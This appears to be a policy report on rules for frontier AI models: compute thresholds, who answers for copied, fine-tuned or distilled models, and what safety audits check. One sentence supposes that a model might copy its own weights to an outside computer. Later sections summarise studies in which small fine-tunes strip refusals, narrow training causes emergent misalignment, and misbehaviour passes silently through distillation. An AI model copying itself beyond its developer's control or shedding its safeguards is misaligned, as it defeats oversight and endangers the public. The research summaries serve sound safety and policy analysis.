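# Rules for frontier AI models and their derivatives: safety audits, limits on copying and bans on dangerous capability research

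## What are these rules and what do they cover?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawmakers in the European Union, several US states and Congress have drafted rules for these models and for the companies that train them (the developers, or "providers" in EU law). Some drafts are now law, one was vetoed and several are still bills. Developers also set rules in the contracts under which they sell access to their models, and they have made public promises about safety.

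The rules mainly target catastrophic risk, which the laws define by numerical thresholds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. According to a lawyers' guide on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, a risk of more than $1 billion in property damage also meets the Act's definition.

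The rules require outsiders to check the developer's safety work, and they prohibit copying a model without permission and developing certain dangerous capabilities. All three rules are easiest to apply when one company holds one model, but models are soon modified or passed to others.

### From one model to many

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the program predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to improve the predictions. A second, much shorter stage uses example conversations and graded answers to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

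Training an AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has this file can run the model on suitable hardware and alter it without the developer's knowledge. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish the weights, and these models are called "open-weight".

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that the total is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in use and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model that uses one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the US state laws.

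A copy is the simplest derivative of a finished model and requires no training. A thief or a business with a licence could make one. In principle, the model itself could too, if it had access to its own weights and to a computer outside the developer's control.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an existing model. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes. Someone else might fine-tune the same model on harmful examples, which can remove the refusals the developer trained into it. Fine-tuning the trillion-weight model above on ten million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in the original training run.

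A developer can distil someone else's model without access to its weights, by sending it a large number of questions and training a second model on the answers. The second model shares no weights with the first, though it may reproduce some of its capabilities. If the second model has ten billion weights and was first trained on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, its whole training takes roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under one per cent of the state threshold.

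Finally, a company can leave the weights unchanged and add software that lets the model browse the web, store memories, run code or work for hours without a person. The combined system may do things that the model alone could not. In this report, a "derivative" is a copy, a fine-tuned version or a model combined with other software. A model trained on another model's outputs is instead called a "distilled model".

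A rule written for the original model can miss any of these. A threshold in FLOP covers the large first training run, but a smaller second run may fall far below it. A safety test is done on one set of weights in one set-up, and its result may not hold after fine-tuning or after someone connects the model to new tools. A duty on "the developer" does not specify which company that is once a second company has changed the model, and laws differ on the answer.

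### What each kind of rule looks like

The clearest example of an audit rule is in Illinois, where SB 315 requires the largest developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party from 1 January 2028. According to Mondaq, the auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. California and New York have otherwise similar laws but do not require these audits.

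A "no-duplication rule" here means any rule against copying a model, whoever or whatever does the copying. No statute uses the term. One example is a bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It targets what Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls adversarial distillation, the systematic extraction of a frontier model's capabilities to train a competitor. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and it would authorise sanctions against them. Whether distillation is theft is disputed. LawAI, a legal research group, objects in a commentary that discussions of the subject often assume it is.

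The clearest example of a ban on dangerous capability research is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying a superintelligent system. They define that as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, that someone could "easily" modify to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, the House version would prohibit anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

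Unlike the other rules, a broadly drafted ban on dangerous capability research could stop the tests that safety audits depend on. To find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, a tester has to try to get that help from it, so dangerous capability research includes work done only to measure a capability.

### Statute, contract and promise

How strongly these rules bind depends on whether they come from a statute, a contract or a voluntary commitment. A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether they agree or not, while a contract binds only those who accepted it. For example, OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, but a company that finds those outputs on a public website may never have accepted the terms. A voluntary commitment is weaker still, because the company that made it can usually withdraw it.

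Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. No law required the delay. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at the firm Baker McKenzie, who counts it among the industry-led safeguards that the federal government has preferred to legislation.

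The categories overlap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but leaves much of the content to them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. A company's own framework thus acquires legal weight. Illinois takes a similar approach, and from January 2027 it will prohibit material misstatements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, according to a guide in the National Law Review.

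Laws also influence what companies promise to do. OpenAI released a voluntary Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and according to Mondaq, the company designed it to fit the requirements of all three states.

### The main instruments in December 2026

Much of the public argument about frontier AI concerns bills, which are not binding until they pass. The table therefore separates them from laws.

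| Instrument | Status | Date of effect | Scope threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million in training cost |
| California SB 53 | Law, signed 29 September 2025 | January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; further duties above $500 million in revenue |
| California SB 813 | Bill of the 2025–26 session; not known to have become law | None | Developers that seek certification from a private body |
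| California AB 1405 | Bill of the 2025–26 session; not known to have become law | None | AI auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, signed December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | January 2027 | As in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 for the first duties, 1 January 2028 for audits and most others | As in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Law | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ FLOP for presumed systemic risk |
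| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in House committee; rewrite under way | None | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Bill; cleared House committee in April 2026, still pending in July | None | Those responsible for model extraction attacks |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Bills in committee since September 2026 | None | 10²⁵ FLOP or more |
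| Human Control Over AI Act | Announced September 2026; no introduction reported | None | AI that can improve itself |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template, with Illinois following the definitions and thresholds of the other two. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 would both have built up a profession of outside checkers, SB 813 through private bodies that certify developers and AB 1405 through a state register of auditors. The status of these two bills is less certain. California's two-year session ended in November 2026, and a bill that had not passed by then cannot carry over. Tam's survey of state laws, from the same month, mentions neither bill.

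Of the federal bills about oversight, the FRONTIER Act has the broadest reach. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of its two lead authors, has since been rewriting it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. On 19 November she released an outline of the new version but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

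The Model Theft Act has advanced most smoothly so far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. By contrast, the Human Control Over AI Act is only a plan, which Representative Ro Khanna described to CNBC. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

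All the federal bills in the table will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers.

### Why so few companies are covered

The state laws apply one test to the model and another to the company that trains it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois law covers any foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Whoever trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

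The revenue test exempts smaller companies from only some of the rules. In Illinois, a start-up that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would not need a safety framework or a yearly audit, but it would still have to publish a transparency report before releasing the model and report serious incidents.

The first test alone excludes nearly everyone because so much computation is expensive. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training AI, can in practice sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 25,000 of them for almost four months and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $140 million before salaries, data or failed experiments. Universities cannot afford that, and most companies that sell AI products have no reason to spend it because they build on somebody else's model.

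According to Mondaq, the laws of all three states apply to developers wherever they are based, as long as their models are accessible to users in those states. In effect, this covers every major developer in the world.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties to test the model, reduce risks and report incidents. Mondaq's guide mistakenly treats this figure as the threshold for all general-purpose models, but the Act also covers smaller ones, with lighter obligations for their providers. The EU's threshold is also less rigid than the American one, because a provider can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

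Lawmakers like to set thresholds by training computation because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger, as Governor Gavin Newsom objected when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that a law based on size could give the public false confidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but imposes much lighter duties. His objection applies, if anything, more strongly to distilled models, because part of their ability comes from another model's training, which isn't counted in their own total.

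The threshold will also cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful exceed it today, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies covered should grow more slowly, because one developer may train several such models and the heavier duties also depend on revenue. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether the definitions need to change. The Sanders and Casar bill would go further and let the head of its new department adjust the threshold annually.

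## Who answers for a copied or fine-tuned model?

When one company alters another's frontier model, a law can hold the original developer, the company that altered it, both or neither responsible for the result. California's SB 1047 assigned this responsibility in more detail than the state laws that followed it. The bill was vetoed, but its definitions show what a legislature has to decide and how easily it can make drafting errors.

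### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) started from a "covered model", one above the thresholds for compute and cost. A "covered model derivative" was then any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with modifications made after training that had nothing to do with fine-tuning
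- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

The original developer answered for derivatives unless someone fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million doing so. In that case, the result was a new covered model, and the fine-tuner became its developer, with the same duties as a company that had trained a model from scratch.

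Those duties also covered derivatives running outside the developer's own servers. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol with tests for whether derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The protocol also had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause such harm, and it could not release the model if the risk remained unreasonable.

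Duties that require physical control were narrower. The developer would have had to be able to shut down its model and the derivatives it controlled, and secure them against intruders. A company that published its weights would not have had to shut down copies on other people's machines, but it would have had to consider in advance what people might do with them.

The bill also limited the developer's liability for what strangers did with its model. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, a policy lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, discusses a bad actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the bad actor could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch, the original developer has not "materially enabled" the harm and is not liable.

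Calvin also explains that a person became a developer under the bill only by personally doing the full threshold amount of fine-tuning, because an open-weight model may already have gone through an unknown amount before someone downloads it. If three companies had each added 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the same model, one after another, they would have added 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but none would have become its developer. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to apply to people who split a fine-tuning run on purpose, but they would not apply to people who never coordinated.

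### The fine-tune that costs less than $10 million

Read literally, the bill leaves out small fine-tunes. A $1 million fine-tune is too small to create a new covered model. It also doesn't meet the fine-tuning clause in the definition of a derivative, which requires a cost of more than $10 million (about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the chip speed and price used earlier). On this reading, the original developer would answer for a stranger's $20 million fine-tune but not for a $1 million one.

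The bill's history suggests that nobody intended this. In the July 2024 version, as described by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), any copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP was a derivative, whatever the fine-tuning cost. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier text likewise gives the threshold for a new covered model in FLOP alone. The August amendments added the $10 million figure, and Calvin's explanation of it concerns only the fine-tuner, who is not a "developer" and has no obligations if they spend less. He does not suggest that the original developer should be released as well. The drafters most likely put the cost condition into both definitions when they needed it in only one.

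Commentators at the time disagreed about what the clause meant. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* read 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the amount of fine-tuning compute at which a model stopped being a derivative, which implies that a model fine-tuned with less remained one. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, read the same figure as the minimum for a fine-tuned model to count as a derivative, which reverses the bill's "not exceeding".

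Other parts of the bill would have closed most of this gap. A fine-tuned model is still a copy, so connecting it to a chat window or a coding tool would have made it a copy "combined with other software" and therefore a derivative, however much the fine-tuning cost. A court might have ruled that the specific clause on fine-tuning overrides the general one on software. Even then, the original developer's safety protocol would have had to address modifications after training, which the bill defines to include any amount of fine-tuning.

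Read alone, one clause puts a cheap fine-tune in neither class, but the bill as a whole probably puts it in one of them. The bill is most likely to miss a file of fine-tuned weights that someone posts online without any software. Unfortunately, people often share open-weight models this way after removing their refusals.

Falling prices would have opened another gap. At $2 an hour, a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit for a fine-tuned derivative, costs about $42 million. If the price of computing fell by more than three quarters, that run would cost less than $10 million. A run slightly over the limit could then be too large to count as a fine-tuned derivative but too cheap to create a new covered model. A state agency could have changed the compute limit from 2027, but no agency could have changed the $10 million threshold.

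### The EU's one-third test

Under the EU AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The original provider normally remains responsible for an unmodified copy, even when another company builds it into a product. But if the original company has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the company that brings the model into the EU becomes the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

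Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model (a downstream modifier) may become the provider of a separate model if it makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this is judged case by case, but a change is generally presumed significant if the modification used more than one-third of the compute used to train the original.

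The test never applies to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that any further training by that company, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however large the run. A customer's fine-tuning can therefore create a new model even when the same work by the original provider would not.

Many developers don't disclose how much compute they used, so a modifier often can't apply the one-third test. If the modifier can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines set the cutoff at one-third of the Act's own threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not.

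According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a modifier who becomes a provider needs to cover only the added compute and data in the technical documentation, the summary of training data and the copyright policy. None of these is a systemic-risk duty. Testing for dangerous capabilities cannot sensibly cover only the part that the modifier added, so a company that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model should not count on the same relief from its systemic-risk duties.

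In its published answers on the guidelines, the European Commission writes that those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". It also notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so ignoring them is risky for a company.

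### One modification under both tests

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and licenses it to another company, which trains it further with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The presumption does not apply because the further training used less than one-third of the original training compute, or 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second company would not become a provider unless the Commission found a significant change on other grounds.

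If the developer keeps its compute figure secret and the second company cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The modification used four and a half times that amount, so the second company is now presumed to be the provider of a new model, even though it has done the same work.

The fallback thus penalises the modifier when the developer doesn't disclose the model's training compute. It also gives the modifier a reason to press for that figure before signing a licence. Sometimes the modifier can estimate it. If the developer discloses that the model has 500 billion weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the modifier back below the threshold.

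SB 1047 would have imposed no duty on either company in this case. The original model was trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶, so it is not a covered model and its copies are not derivatives under the bill. The modification brings the total to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

If the original model had been trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the bill would have applied. The same modification uses half the compute required for a new covered model and would cost about $21 million at $2 an hour, so it falls within the fine-tuning clause. The result is a derivative, and the original developer answers for it. The EU's threshold, one-third of the original model's training compute, would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than the modification uses.

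SB 1047's threshold was a fixed amount of compute, whereas the EU's is one-third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 10²⁷ FLOP, a modifier could use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and stay below the EU threshold, even though that is three times the amount at which the US state laws class a model as frontier.

### What the state laws in force leave open

The three state laws use a compute threshold and do not define a derivative. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a model's total compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The New York and Illinois laws use almost the same wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that training after the main run could therefore push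 a model over the threshold, and advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

SB 53's rules for frontier developers won't apply to most people who copy or fine-tune a frontier model, because the law defines "frontier developer" more narrowly than "frontier model". A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A hospital that fine-tunes a frontier model has not done so. Someone who only runs a copy, even a stolen one, has trained nothing and so isn't a frontier developer either.

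These definitions can leave a model without a responsible developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights, and an unconnected company trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so on Cooley's reading the result could be a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so neither appears to be a frontier developer. The amended RAISE Act defines the developer the same way and has the same gap (New York State Senate, 2026).

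The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier developer more loosely, as a person who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the specification for such a model. The more natural reading is that only the fine-tuner's own compute counts, as in California. But because the specification includes the original training run, someone could argue that the compute from that run counts toward the fine-tuner's total too.

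Illinois came close to settling the point. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, would have added two sentences to the definition of "frontier developer". The original trainer would not have been the frontier developer of a version created by an unaffiliated person, and that person would have been its frontier developer only if they met the definition with respect to the new version. Neither the engrossed bill nor the enacted law contains these sentences. Legislators may have rejected the rule or thought it unnecessary, and a court would have to decide the point without knowing which.

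The original developer keeps some responsibility under all three laws. "Deploying" a frontier model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers deployment. A large developer that publishes its weights should therefore consider, in its safety framework, what people could do with altered copies. SB 1047 would have required the developer to take reasonable care to prevent the harm, while the state laws in force require it to publish its approach and follow it.

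A frontier developer must publish a new transparency report before deploying a "substantially modified version" of its own model. The laws set no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. Each large developer decides for itself what counts as substantial and must explain in its framework how it does so.

| Law | Unmodified copy | Small fine-tune by an outsider | When the modifier takes over |
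|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Original developer | Original developer, with a possible gap below $10 million | At 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and over $10 million |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Original developer, for the risks of its own release | The same | When its own compute exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | Probably the same, but the wording is looser |
| EU AI Act | Original provider, unless it excluded EU use | Original provider, for the model it released | After a significant change, presumed above one-third of the original compute |

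### New York's lost clause on distilled models

The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), went further. It counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distilled model's training compute cost more than $5 million. The amendments of March 2026 replaced the whole article, and Cooley confirms that they removed the distillation clause.

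The loss was smaller than it looks, because the distilled model described earlier would cost about $1.25 million to train and would have fallen below the $5 million threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The original Act put duties only on a "large developer", a company that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on imitating a rival's model would have produced a frontier model under the Act but had no duties. In practice, the clause would mostly have covered the small, cheap versions that the largest companies distil from their own models. Whether distilling another company's model is lawful is a separate question.

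The amendment also removed two provisions about models that someone other than the developer acquires or modifies. Under the first, a company that transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model also transferred its duties to the buyer. The second required the developer's safety protocol to describe tests for whether anyone could modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk. The new list of what a framework must contain does not include a description of these tests.

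### How little training it takes to change a model

All these rules treat a modification as more important the more compute it uses. That is a fair approximation for gains in general capability but a bad one for the loss of safeguards. The ten-million-token fine-tune described earlier costs roughly $80 in chip time, and a run of that size can be more than enough to remove a model's refusals.

To test how small such a run could be, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, fine-tuned 15 open-weight models, each on a single mildly harmful request. They then measured how often the models complied with many other kinds of harmful request. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, compliance rose from 13 to 93 per cent. A modification of that size is far below any threshold in the laws above.

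Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave harmfully on unrelated ones, even if the person doing it intends no harm. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as questions about its wishes for the future. The original model gave almost none. The questions were selected to bring out the effect, so the figure doesn't measure how often such answers would occur in everyday use.

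Some safeguards withstand more fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such material, much longer than models whose safeguards came from later training. By the rule of thumb, fine-tuning on that many tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, still thousands of times below the EU's lowest fallback line. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A safeguard that survives fine-tuning can therefore fail when someone combines the model with other software, which is a good reason to count such combinations as derivatives, as SB 1047 did.

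Distillation raises a different problem, because a model can inherit traits that aren't visible in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate thousands of number sequences. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. In another test, the first model had been made to misbehave, and the second picked up some of that behaviour from the numbers alone.

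The effect largely vanished when the two models came from different base models, which limits the danger from a rival who distils a model into an unrelated one, at least by this route. It matters more within a family of models, for instance when a developer trains a new version on the outputs of an older one. New York's dropped clause would not have covered these experiments, because it defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one, and the two models were the same size.

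Taken together, the results support keeping the original developer responsible for small modifications. A cheap fine-tune adds little knowledge and mostly releases abilities that the original training run created. Only the original developer can test for those abilities before anyone else has the weights. The results don't support treating a modification as safe just because it was cheap.

### When an earlier assessment can be reused

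A developer may release a dozen versions of a model in a year, and repeating every safety test on each would be slow and expensive. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. It allows a lighter assessment of a particular risk if the provider can show that, for that risk, the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

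The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment already, and the provider must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must not score higher on relevant quick capability tests or create materially different routes to harm. It must also have no known differences in design, behaviour, safeguards or available tools that could be expected to increase the risk.

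This test works better than compute for a version with its refusals removed. That version might score the same as the original on every knowledge benchmark, but its safeguards are different, so the old assessment would not apply to it. The test works less well for traits that pass unnoticed from one model to another. In the owl experiment, anyone inspecting the training data would have found only numbers, so they would have had no known difference to report.

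The code also helps only those who already have duties. A provider can use it to avoid repeating work on its own next version, but a downstream modifier below the one-third line never had to make an assessment, so it has none to carry over.

### The open-model developers' case for high thresholds

Developers who publish their weights have argued most strongly for high thresholds, since others can modify their models without asking. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued against SB 1047 in Fortune in August 2024. She wrote that no developer can predict every use of a model, and that holding the original developer liable for other people's misuse would make companies reluctant to release models openly. She argued that this would hurt universities and small companies most, because they depend on those models.

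The thresholds also address a related worry that someone who adapts an open model could inherit the duties of the large company that trained it. Calvin presents SB 1047's $10 million threshold as a protection for the open-source community, and the European Commission says the one-third threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without heavy regulation. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes has no laboratory for testing whether the model can help make a pathogen. Requiring the hospital to run such tests would probably add paperwork and improve safety very little.

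Some evidence also suggests that openness can add less danger than its critics fear. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, researchers fine-tuned one of them to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and only slightly better in biology than open models already available. However, the researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and their result concerns a single model in 2025 and would not carry over to a stronger one.

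The reply is that high thresholds only move responsibility to the original developer. If small modifiers are exempt, public safety depends on the care that developer takes before release, a duty Li opposed. A legislature that accepted both arguments would leave nobody responsible for a cheap and dangerous modification. California's legislators seem to have seen part of this problem. They wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

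The experiment on gpt-oss suggests a workable way to divide responsibility. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try the most harmful fine-tuning it can think of and use the result to decide whether to release them. This doesn't require it to foresee every use, and it costs far less than training the model did. Anyone who later strips out the safeguards could answer for doing that, however little compute it took. The EU guidelines leave some room for such a rule, because the legal question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk, and using one-third of the compute is only an indication of that. But in its published answers, the Commission treats the one-third threshold as the condition for becoming a provider, and a company that spends $80 on fine-tuning will reasonably conclude that the Act does not apply to it.

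## What must a safety audit check?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a bill in Congress would go further. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write about themselves. How much the audits achieve depends on what the auditor has to check. "Audit" can refer to several kinds of check, and a developer can do well on one and badly on another.

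### Testing, compliance and adequacy

In model testing, outsiders run experiments on the model itself. They might ask it to attack a practice computer network, or fine-tune it to see how easily its refusals can be removed. The results are evidence of what the model can do in a particular set-up.

A compliance audit examines the company and can be completed without running the model. The auditor reads the developer's safety framework and the law to see what they require, then goes through records, interviews staff and reports whether the company met those requirements.

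In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the remaining risk would be low enough if the company followed its framework exactly. They have to decide whether the framework covers the right dangers, whether its tests can detect them and whether its safeguards would work. They also need a standard for how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values.

A developer can pass a compliance audit with a weak framework. For example, a hypothetical company, Northlake, promises to give each new model a multiple-choice virology test before release. It will treat a model as dangerous only if the model scores above 90 per cent, in which case the head of safety will review the release.

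Northlake's latest model scores 84 per cent. The company releases it and lets customers fine-tune it. A compliance auditor finds the test questions, the dated score and the release record, and correctly reports that Northlake followed its framework.

Outside testers then connect the model to a search tool and fine-tune away its refusals. The modified model helps people with no laboratory training correct their mistakes in a dangerous procedure, which a multiple-choice test could not have revealed. An adequacy reviewer could have predicted problems from the framework alone. Northlake doesn't explain why it set the threshold at 90 per cent, it tests knowledge rather than practical help, and it doesn't test the model after fine-tuning. Crossing the threshold would also only trigger a review.

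Conversely, if a stricter rival promises twelve tests and completes eleven, its auditor will report a deviation, even though its model may be much safer than Northlake's. If audits check only whether a company kept its commitments, its lawyers have a reason to promise less.

### What Illinois requires, step by step

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies only to large frontier developers, which exceed both the 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

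The Illinois General Assembly defined the job as an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on safety frameworks. Under that section, a large developer must:

- publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, among them how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally
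- review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model
- send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework

The audit therefore checks more than whether the company kept its own promises. It does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections of the Act.

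None of these requirements sets a level of safety that the developer must reach. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" each of ten topics, and Northlake's describes how it sets its threshold. One topic is how the developer itself reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model. Northlake could meet this requirement by describing the meeting with its head of safety.

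The ban on misleading statements lets the auditor indirectly question whether a company's safety work is adequate. Suppose Northlake announced that its testing had ruled out the possibility that its model could seriously help someone build biological weapons, after its own scientists had told managers that the test could not show this. The auditor could report the announcement as a breach. However, the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a cautious company can avoid a breach by claiming less.

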